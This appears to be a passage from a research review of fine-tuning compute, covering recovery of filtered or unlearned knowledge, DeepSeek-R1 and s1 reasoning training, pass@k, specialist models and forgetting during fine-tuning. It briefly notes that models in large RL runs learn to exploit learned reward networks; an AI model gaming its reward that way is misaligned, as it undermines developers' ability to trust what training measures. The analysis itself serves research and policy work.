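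In a small experiment, Rosati and colleagues suppressed a small language model's ability to recognise certain kinds of news story, then counted the training updates it needed to regain that ability. One version of the model needed 280 updates, and a rescaled version with identical outputs needed 25. This was a single run, but it shows that relearning speed can vary more than tenfold while the model's knowledge stays the same.

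Relearning speed is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten, especially over a few hundred updates. Deeb and Roger's test is less exposed to this problem because it measures whether a model recovers facts that the training never mentioned. Rosati and colleagues make a narrower claim in their discussion than in their introduction. They describe the result as a limit on what information removal can certify, "not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering". The evidence supports the narrower claim. Filtering kept knowledge out of the Deep Ignorance models, but the amount of training needed to restore it is less certain than the 10,000-step figure suggests.

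### The smallest fraction known to be enough

In other experiments, researchers kept training the filtered model until it caught up, which sometimes took much less than 0.055%. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The largest filtered model needed 100,000 tokens, or about 0.0005% of its pretraining.

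They also tried to make relearning harder. Every 50 steps during pretraining, they added one step that trained the model to be worse at predicting medical text. This raised the number of tokens needed for relearning twentyfold, to 2.09 million, but that was still only 0.010% of pretraining. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining raised the number only to 150,000.

Maiwald and colleagues pretrained protein models, which predict missing parts of a protein instead of words, on about 315 billion tokens that included no viral proteins. They then fine-tuned the models on the excluded proteins. Within 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, every model predicted viral proteins as well as its counterpart trained on unfiltered data, and the most expensive case cost less than $80.

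| Experiment | Model | Outcome | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | Language model, 1 billion parameters | Caught up on predicting medical text | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | Language model, 1 billion parameters | Caught up on predicting medical text | 2.09 million | 0.010% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Reported as resisting | 305 million | 0.055% |
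| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Caught up on predicting viral proteins | Up to 1,400 million | Up to 0.44% |

Rathi and Radford estimate that removing medical documents from the training data left their largest model no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute, and that removing individual words and phrases instead left it level with one trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. By that measure, a very small fine-tuning run can make up for the loss of most of the pretraining compute.

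The lowest figure, 0.0005%, probably overstates how easily facts return. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical paper, which depends partly on knowing how such papers are written. The unfiltered model had learned mostly from educational web pages and had not been fine-tuned on papers. A filtered model could therefore match it by learning the papers' style and common vocabulary, without learning as much medicine. 0.0005% is the smallest fraction known to restore prediction, but the smallest fraction that restores the missing facts is still unknown.

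It is also unclear whether larger models need a smaller or larger fraction of pretraining to restore the knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with filtering alone, the number of tokens needed stayed at around 100,000 while pretraining grew ninefold, so the fraction fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed a smaller fraction. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite with proteins. Their two smallest models had caught up by the first check, after 0.04% of pretraining, while larger ones took longer because filtering had left them further behind. They pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, whereas the other two groups gave larger models more. If the number of tokens needed depends mainly on how much knowledge is missing, the fraction will keep shrinking as developers pretrain on more text.

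## Reasoning gained from reinforcement learning and small example sets

Fine-tuning can turn a model that gives quick answers into one that works through hard problems. Two results from early 2025 show how little compute this can take. A 26-minute supervised run raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 27% to 50%, using a few millionths of the compute needed to pretrain such a model. A much longer reinforcement learning run raised another model's score on the same competition from 16% to 78%, using 3.6% as much chip time as training the original model. Reinforcement learning runs have been getting larger. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to reason or brings out reasoning it had already learned.

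### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with pretraining only. This training used no worked solutions, so R1-Zero is a fairly clean test of what this kind of reinforcement learning does on its own.

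Each step covered 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. For each question, the step went as follows:

1. The model writes 16 attempts. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks them. A correct attempt earns a reward, and an attempt that puts its reasoning between the required markers earns another.
3. The software compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group of 16.
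4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

A number called the advantage sets the direction and size of the push:

advantage = (reward for the attempt − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct, and the only reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, while the others get −0.26. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. A group with no successes contributes nothing to the update.

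All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, because the program checks only the final answer. To keep the updates from going too far, the algorithm limits how much a single update can gain from changing an attempt's probability. It also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which the software replaces with the latest version every 400 steps. Guo and colleagues avoided using another neural network to score the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such networks in large training runs.

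### What DeepSeek's models gained

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and its score on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when they took the most common answer from several attempts. On the hardest of five levels in the MATH problem set, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

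Some of the improvement depends on these longer answers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and scores jumped. The finished model therefore uses more compute to answer each hard question, which a count of training compute does not include.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek returned to the same base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. The company then applied reinforcement learning, more supervised fine-tuning on both reasoning and ordinary writing, and a second round of reinforcement learning. The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant made from the same base.

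| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese high-school olympiad | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU, general academic knowledge | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% |
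| The Chinese version of SimpleQA | 68.0% | 63.7% |

The largest gains were in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program could check the answers during training. Scores on tests of stored knowledge changed by only a few points, and one fell. Software repair improved only modestly. Guo and colleagues attribute this to doing little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because checking the results took too long.

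The comparison may understate what reasoning training added, because V3 is not a fully independent baseline. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had already improved V3's reasoning by distilling from a model in the R1 series.

Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the whole gain. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this does not remove paraphrases. AIME 2024 predates the July 2024 cutoff for V3's pretraining data, but the gain was almost as large on the Chinese olympiad, which took place after the cutoff.

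### What R1 cost

DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800 chips and published the GPU-hours for each stage. V3 took 2,788,000 GPU-hours in total, including 2,664,000 for pretraining.

| Stage of the R1 project | GPU-hours | Share of V3's total |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating examples for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
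| Total | 147,000 | 5.3% |

The R1 project cost $294,000 at two dollars per GPU hour. Neither model's total includes earlier research, such as DeepSeek's trials of the R1 method on a smaller model with about 30 billion parameters.

R1's compute fraction depends on whether R1-Zero's training is included. Guo and colleagues report that they used reasoning developed by R1-Zero to train other models. If R1-Zero counts as a separate teacher, the European Commission's rules exclude its training. R1 would then account for 46,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.6% of V3's total.

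The fraction in FLOP is probably much smaller than the fraction in GPU-hours. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million attempts, and DeepSeek trained on each of them once. On top of the 8 FLOP per parameter that it takes to generate a token and train on it, the reference copy used about 2 more. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt averaged 8,000 tokens. The run would then have covered 42.6 billion tokens, at 10 FLOP per parameter each instead of the 6 that pretraining takes. Compared with V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, that is

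(42.6 billion × 10/6) ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

This estimate is about a seventh of the 3.6% estimated from chip time. It leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute in long answers, so the true figure may be higher. But chips run well below their pretraining speed while generating rollouts, so the figure based on chip time should be somewhat higher.

### A thousand worked examples

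Supervised fine-tuning can produce some of the same gains with much less compute. In his dissertation, Yang describes s1-32B, a model trained on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini Thinking Experimental. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba that had already been through post-training.

The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at two dollars an hour. If each chip ran at 400 trillion operations per second, the run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, as in the earlier worked example, takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run's compute would be 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ of that pretraining compute, or one part in 290,000.

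Yang compares the result with the base and with other models of about the same size:

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's 32B model distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

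AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% means solving 15 of them instead of eight. Scores also rose on the other two tests, which together have hundreds of questions.

About half the answers in the 1,000 examples were wrong. Yang takes this as a sign that the model was learning patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers. He also argues that if 1,000 examples are enough, the ability must already have been in the pretrained weights, and that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining.

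The first part of that argument is persuasive for most of s1's gain. A thousand examples could hardly teach competition mathematics from scratch, and training on the full pool of 59,000 was not much better. The gain appeared quickly and then levelled off, as one would expect from elicitation. But DeepSeek's distilled model solved more AIME problems after training on 800 times as many examples. The extra examples may have taught it something, or R1 may have been a better teacher. Yang leaves open whether 1,000 examples could match that score. His claim about all post-training goes well beyond what this experiment can show.

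### How much credit the fine-tuning deserves

Like other distillation runs, the s1 run took little compute partly because another developer, Google, had already trained the teacher model. A student model can learn to divide a problem into cases or check its work even from a strong model's wrong solutions.

R1-Zero had no teacher model during fine-tuning, but it may have benefited indirectly from other models. Guo and colleagues observed that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, and they acknowledge that the base model had been trained on a significant volume of worked reasoning. They say this allowed the model to generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

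A base model without that preparation may respond less well. Gandhi and colleagues found in 2025 that some models improved less than others under identical reinforcement learning, as Qu (2026) notes in *Primitives and Paths*. The models that improved less initially lacked habits such as checking their work, backtracking and setting themselves smaller goals. Continued pretraining on text rich in those habits substantially increased their later gains. A small reinforcement learning run might therefore look very effective because someone else had already done the training that prepared the model for it.

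A low starting score can also make a gain look larger than it is. R1-Zero's 15.6% came from V3-Base, which had no training in how to set out an answer. The very short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for pretrained models show how misleading such a score can be. A well-chosen prompt might likewise have raised V3-Base's score before any reinforcement learning. The s1 comparison is less affected because its base already followed instructions and scored 84% on MATH-500.

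The improvement is real for someone using the model, even if all these objections are correct. The objections concern what caused it and whether the same fraction of compute would improve a different base model as much.

### Counting success over several attempts

The dispute over elicitation and acquisition has centred on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

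1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In a hypothetical set of ten problems, a model has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it has a 90% chance on six of the problems and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts allowed (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 16 | 81% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model does more than five times as well with one attempt, but it does worse with 16 because the training has made some successes reliable at the expense of others.

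Real models show something similar. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, who found that base models matched or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was large. Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens patterns of reasoning that the base model already prefers. On this view, even a dramatic improvement on a single attempt is elicitation.

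A model can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve 63% of the problems if it had 1,000 attempts at each. To account for this, Yue and colleagues checked whether the reasoning was valid in a sample of the base models' correct answers. Qu also points out that no finite number of attempts can distinguish a solution the model will never produce from one it would produce extremely rarely.

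It is also debatable whether a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has the ability. By the test that Greenblatt and colleagues proposed, it would need to give good answers across a representative set of inputs when prompted reasonably. Most users see one answer and have no program to pick the right one from a thousand. Reliability matters even more in a long task. An assistant that gets each of 20 independent steps right 90% of the time will complete the whole task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. Training that only made each step more reliable would still make the assistant useful for a task it usually failed before.

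### Combining skills the model already has

Other experiments have found that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen existing abilities. Qu describes a controlled 2025 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues first taught models separate functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then enabled the models to carry out the combination, and they could apply what they had learned in new settings. Because the models already knew the separate functions but not how to combine them, neither "elicitation" nor "acquisition" describes the result very well.

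The training before reinforcement learning also affects the outcome. According to Qu, Bansal and colleagues found in 2026 that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended to narrow the range of a model's answers. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from partway through pretraining, it could improve success over many attempts (pass@k) as well as on the first. A flat pass@k curve may therefore result from a particular sequence of training stages rather than a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

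Qu proposes measuring two properties of the base model before training. One is how often it produces a complete, correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. The other is whether it can carry out each component skill when it doesn't have to combine them. The expected effect of reinforcement learning depends on both.

| Complete solutions | Component skills | Likely effect of reinforcement learning |
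|---|---|---|
| Appear in a realistic number of attempts | Present | Makes existing solutions more reliable |
| Very rare or never seen | Present | Can teach the model to combine its skills, if some attempts succeed |
| Very rare or never seen | Missing | Little, until other training supplies the skills |

Qu tested the framework on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some versions of the models could reliably carry out every component of a task but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations of components, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

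If a model in reinforcement learning solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain a success only 1.6% of the time. The other groups give the model nothing to learn from. Progress on easier problems may raise the odds, but if every problem is this hard, a longer run mostly produces more failures. A few supervised examples could then improve the model more than a very large increase in reinforcement learning compute.

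Qu acknowledges that the boundaries between her categories are unclear, and dividing a real problem into component skills is much harder than dividing f(g(x)). Her framework still makes the disagreement easier to understand, because Yue and colleagues studied models that could already find many of the solutions, while Yuan and colleagues designed a case in which the models had only the component skills.

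### When researchers control the pretraining

Shen and colleagues used chess because they could choose the pretraining data and check every move, whereas nobody can be sure what an ordinary language model has learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward only if it found every move in the solution.

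They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The better a model had become at predicting human moves, the higher it scored after a given amount of reinforcement learning. They fitted the results with a formula of this form:

score = f(pretraining error) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

RL stands for reinforcement learning, and the reference compute is a fixed amount used for comparison. The first term is a model's expected performance at that reference amount, given its pretraining. In the second term, g is the number of points gained with each tenfold increase in RL compute. This gain was higher for models pretrained on more tokens, and somewhat higher for larger models.

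If a developer pretrains a model for longer, a fine-tuning run of a fixed size becomes a smaller fraction of total compute. According to the formula, the run also starts from a better model, which improves faster with extra reinforcement learning compute. A lower compute fraction can therefore go with a larger improvement.

The pattern also appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters, which Shen and colleagues trained mainly on mathematical text. They put 14 versions, pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, through the same later stages of training. The versions with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster. This is an early result from one small model, but it suggests the relationship isn't limited to chess.

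The researchers also used chess to examine the pass@k dispute. Reinforcement learning steadily improved success on one attempt, but success over 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model had preferred from the start, which helps explain why the gains over 16 attempts were small.

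Shen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does not simply sharpen a model's earlier behavior. Their evidence supports this in the sense that the changes varied across positions and did not fit a single sharpening formula. It is weaker evidence that the models discovered something new, because a model that rarely chooses a move may still be able to find it. For example, a move with a 4% probability would appear at least once in 16 samples 48% of the time.

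Reinforcement learning can teach a skill from scratch. Shen and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself, without first imitating people. A language model chooses from so many possible sequences of words that, without pretraining, it would almost never earn a reward. After pretraining, some of its attempts succeed. Pretraining is therefore necessary in practice, but that doesn't mean everything the model later learns was already in the pretrained model.

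### How large post-training has become

DeepSeek's ordinary post-training for V3 took 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of the model's total. The R1 project took 29 times as much. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 Think used even more relative to its base model. Its extra 21 days of reinforcement learning took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 11% of the time spent on the base model's pretraining, midtraining and long-context stages. That excludes the reinforcement learning already done for the previous version. These percentages measure chip time, and the percentages of FLOP are probably lower.

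| Training | Share of the chip time spent on the original model |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, post-training | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 project, including R1-Zero | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, additional reinforcement learning only | 11% |

Three cases from two organisations show that a general description of fine-tuning as 1% of pretraining compute is out of date for reasoning models, but they do not establish an industry-wide trend.

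Shen and colleagues describe 2025 work by Khatri and colleagues that modelled performance during reinforcement learning as an S-shaped curve. As compute increases, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. Two runs with the same compute fraction may therefore add very different amounts of capability, depending on where each model is on its curve. A developer cannot estimate the ceiling reliably until training approaches it.

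The total also doesn't show how a developer used the compute. Wilhelm and Kao compared runs with roughly equal budgets and found that the best way to divide compute among generating answers, grading them and updating weights depended on what they measured. For a 3-billion-parameter model using a learned grader, the setting with the highest accuracy on separate mathematics tests put more compute into updates than the setting with the highest reward during training. The best runs for each type of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

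Shen and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget. In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32% of total compute. Extrapolating across model sizes, they estimated the best share to be about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

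Those are shares of the whole budget, whereas the European Commission compares a modification with the original model alone. A developer who spends 28% on reinforcement learning and 72% on pretraining has a compute fraction of 28 ÷ 72, or 39%, which is above the Commission's threshold of one third. Reinforcement learning reaches that threshold at 25% of the combined budget. Chess models are very different from commercial language models, and the best split is likely to differ for other tasks. But if it shifts in the same direction at larger scales, an outside company that gave an open-weight base model the full recommended amount of reinforcement learning could cross the threshold without adding much new knowledge.

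## What it costs to add expertise in a field

Developers trained the best-documented specialist models on tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from the field, in one case half as many as in the base model's own training. Much smaller runs can raise scores sharply when the base model already has most of the knowledge. A run of a given size can add a great deal of expertise or almost none, depending on the text.

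### Format, skill and facts

In law, for example, a model can learn the field's format and vocabulary, such as how a contract sets out its clauses. It can get better at legal tasks, such as finding two clauses that conflict. It can also learn facts missing from its pretraining data, such as the wording of a new statute.

Format takes the least training, as the 1,000 examples in LIMA and the 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiment suggest.

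Developers improve a model's skill by training it on questions with worked answers, or by reinforcement learning if a program can check the results. The question-and-answer sets described below contain about 70 to 100 million tokens, and developers often train on them several times.

Developers usually add knowledge of a whole field through continued pretraining, which resumes next-token prediction on text from that field. They often mix in general text so that the model keeps its other abilities. These runs are long because a field contains many facts and the developer rarely knows which ones the model lacks. The training also improves the model's formatting and skill, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model learned new facts.

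Collecting enough text is a large job in itself. For *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on a known collection of mathematical web pages and used it to find similar pages among 40 billion others. They looked for websites where the classifier had picked out more than a tenth of the pages, marked the mathematical parts by hand, and retrained the classifier with these additions. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens.

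### Minerva, Code Llama and DeepSeekMath

Google made Minerva in 2022 by training its PaLM models further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers that PaLM had not seen. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, report these results, with PaLM's score first and Minerva's second:

| Parameters | Further training tokens | MATH | GSM8K | Science and technology part of MMLU |
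|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 164 billion | 1.5% → 14.1% | 4.1% → 16.2% | 22.0% → 35.6% |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 4.4% → 27.6% | 33.0% → 52.4% | 39.1% → 53.9% |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 8.8% → 33.6% | 56.5% → 58.8% | 58.7% → 63.9% |

Davidson and colleagues put Minerva's fine-tuning at about 10% of pretraining compute, but the fraction differed among the three models. If the underlying PaLM models had equally long pretraining, the fraction was about six times as high for the smallest Minerva as for the largest. Yet the largest gained twice as many points as the smallest on competition mathematics (MATH). It gained only 2.3 points on school mathematics (GSM8K), where PaLM was already fairly good.

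The fractions for Meta's Code Llama are easier to calculate. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) started with Llama 2, which Meta had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained it further on a mixture that was 85% code. They also made a Python version of each model by training it on another 100 billion tokens. The scores are for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automated tests.

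| Parameters | Extra tokens | Share of Llama 2's tokens | Llama 2 | Code Llama | Python version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 500 billion | 25% | 12.2% | 33.5% | 38.4% |
| 13 billion | 500 billion | 25% | 20.1% | 36.0% | 43.3% |
| 34 billion | 500 billion | 25% | 22.6% | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| 70 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 30.5% | 53.0% | 57.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama scored slightly higher than the general 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Scores also rose in other programming languages. Code Llama plausibly acquired new capability, because it trained on more than five times the roughly 80 billion tokens of code in Llama 2's pretraining. The 70-billion-parameter Code Llama's further training used twice the fraction of pretraining compute that the smaller models' did, but it gained 22.5 points, compared with 26.2 for the 34-billion-parameter model.

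DeepSeek made DeepSeekMath, which has 7 billion parameters, by training one of its code models on another 500 billion tokens. If the code model had already seen at least 1.5 trillion tokens, this added at most a third as many. DeepSeekMath scored 64.2% on GSM8K and 36.2% on MATH, beating the largest Minerva model, which has 77 times as many parameters.

Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on mathematical questions with solutions, for 500 steps of 256 sequences, each up to about 4,000 tokens long. That is at most about 520 million tokens, a thousandth of the number used in continued pretraining, but the MATH score rose by another 10.6 points. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, raised the score to 51.7%. The small stages may have added so much because the model had already learned the mathematics during continued pretraining.

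### Why equal fractions can give unequal gains

Several experiments have used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, so very different amounts of training can be compared on the same model. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained it on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, and separately on a set of 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers.

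| Training of Llama 2 7B | Tokens | Share of pretraining | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 12.2% |
| Questions and answers, eight passes | 0.58 billion | 0.03% | 49.7% |
| Python code | 20 billion | 1% | 26.3% |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 25% | 33.5% |

The smallest run produced by far the highest HumanEval score, and scores mostly fell as the compute fraction rose. GPT-4 had helped to create that run's examples, so this was partly distillation, and the examples looked much more like the test than ordinary code does. The two groups also sampled answers differently. HumanEval covers only short, self-contained problems, so the table doesn't show that the question-and-answer model was better at programming overall. Code Llama could also fill in missing parts of a program and work with files of up to 100,000 tokens.

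Shao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained separate copies of a general model with 1.3 billion parameters on different collections of mathematical text. Each copy trained on 150 billion tokens, so all of them used the same compute. CMATH is a test of Chinese school mathematics.

| Collection | Size in tokens | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | None | 2.9% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
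| MathPile | 8.9 billion | 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 11.5% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion | 14.3% | 11.2% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2 billion | 23.8% | 13.6% | 41.5% |

Training on MathPile, which is mostly scientific papers, brought almost no gain in English and did serious damage in Chinese. Size explains only part of the difference between MathPile and DeepSeek's own collection. The model went through MathPile about 17 times and DeepSeek's collection little more than once, but DeepSeek's collection was already ahead of Proof-Pile-2 after 50 billion tokens, when the model had seen Proof-Pile-2 only once.

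A specialist model can also do worse than a better general model. Shao and colleagues compared Llemma 7B, which was trained for mathematics, with Mistral 7B, a general model of the same size. Mistral scored higher on five of the eight mathematics and science tests. Llemma was built from a different model, so the training may well have improved it, but a user choosing between the two would often have been better off with Mistral. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that LLaMA-65B, a general model with no fine-tuning on mathematics, also beat the 62-billion-parameter Minerva on GSM8K.

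These specialists date from 2022 to 2024, and general models have improved greatly since. Olmo 3.1 Think, for example, scored far higher on MATH than DeepSeekMath, though it has more than four times as many parameters. A specialist's lead over general models may therefore not last long, even if its training worked.

### How pretraining multiplies a small dataset

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much pretraining on one kind of text helps with another. They fine-tuned models on Python code after pretraining on ordinary text, and trained others on Python from scratch. They then worked out how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to predict code as well as the fine-tuned one. They call this amount the effective data transferred, and for fairly small fine-tuning datasets it followed a simple formula:

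effective data transferred = 19,000 × (fine-tuning characters)^0.18 × (parameters)^0.38

A model with 100 million parameters, fine-tuned on 1 million characters of Python, would get

19,000 × (10⁶)^0.18 × (10⁸)^0.38 ≈ 250 million characters

Pretraining multiplies the value of the smaller dataset about 250 times. With 10 million characters, the amount transferred rises only to about 380 million, and the multiplier falls to 38. Pretraining therefore helps most, relative to the size of the dataset, when there is little text from the new field.

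The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the base model, and the same run can do much more for a large model pretrained on a related subject. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the effective data by 2.4, about as much as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues also fitted the constants for models whose pretraining text included other programming languages. Under that fit, the same 1 million characters of Python would give a transfer of about 870 million characters.

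Hernandez and colleagues also found that pretraining could do harm, which they called ossification. With plenty of Python to learn from, small models trained from scratch ended up better than small models pretrained on text. They thought larger models might behave differently, and the later Code Llama experiments suggest that they do. Rozière and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on Code Llama's data. By the end, it predicted the text only as well as Code Llama had about halfway through its training, after 240 billion fewer tokens, and the gap was still growing.

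The 2021 formula has no term for the length of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses one that does:

prediction error = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining tokens (plus one), f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiment. More pretraining shrinks the term with A but does not change G. If G is large, the field is so unlike the pretraining text that only more text from that field will help. If G is small, a well-pretrained model needs little fine-tuning data. The fraction of compute required for fine-tuning should therefore differ between fields, even for the same base model.

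Hernandez and colleagues tested only transfer to Python, and measured how well models predicted code rather than how well they performed tasks. Their exact constants probably don't apply to medicine or law, or to models a thousand times larger.

### Teaching facts and losing others

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when fine-tuning includes facts the model doesn't know. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S simple questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They put each question into ten prompts and, for each prompt, collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

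The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its score on separate test questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, but it did worse on the test questions. When it was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on test facts that the original model had known well fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%. Training for as long on facts it partly knew lowered that accuracy by less than a percentage point.

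Gekhman and colleagues fitted the results with a straight-line formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the dataset that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

Each new fact the model learned hurt it slightly more than each familiar fact helped. The researchers concluded that models acquire facts mostly in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts.

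Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed the effect on newer open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned about 95% of the new facts, while its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. The fall did not occur when the training data contained only known facts.

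However, they found that most of this loss is avoidable. They trained a copy of the model for one pass on known facts and froze it. While the model learned the new facts, they penalised it for drifting away from the frozen copy's predictions. It still learned nearly as many new facts, and the loss fell to about 2 points. In a further experiment, they taught the model the locations of invented places. It forgot real places when the invented ones had realistic names, but forgot almost nothing when they had random codes instead, even with a million new facts. So the forgetting came from new facts interfering with old ones that the model represented in a similar way, not from a lack of capacity.

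*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models become more likely to produce a newly learned answer even where it is irrelevant.

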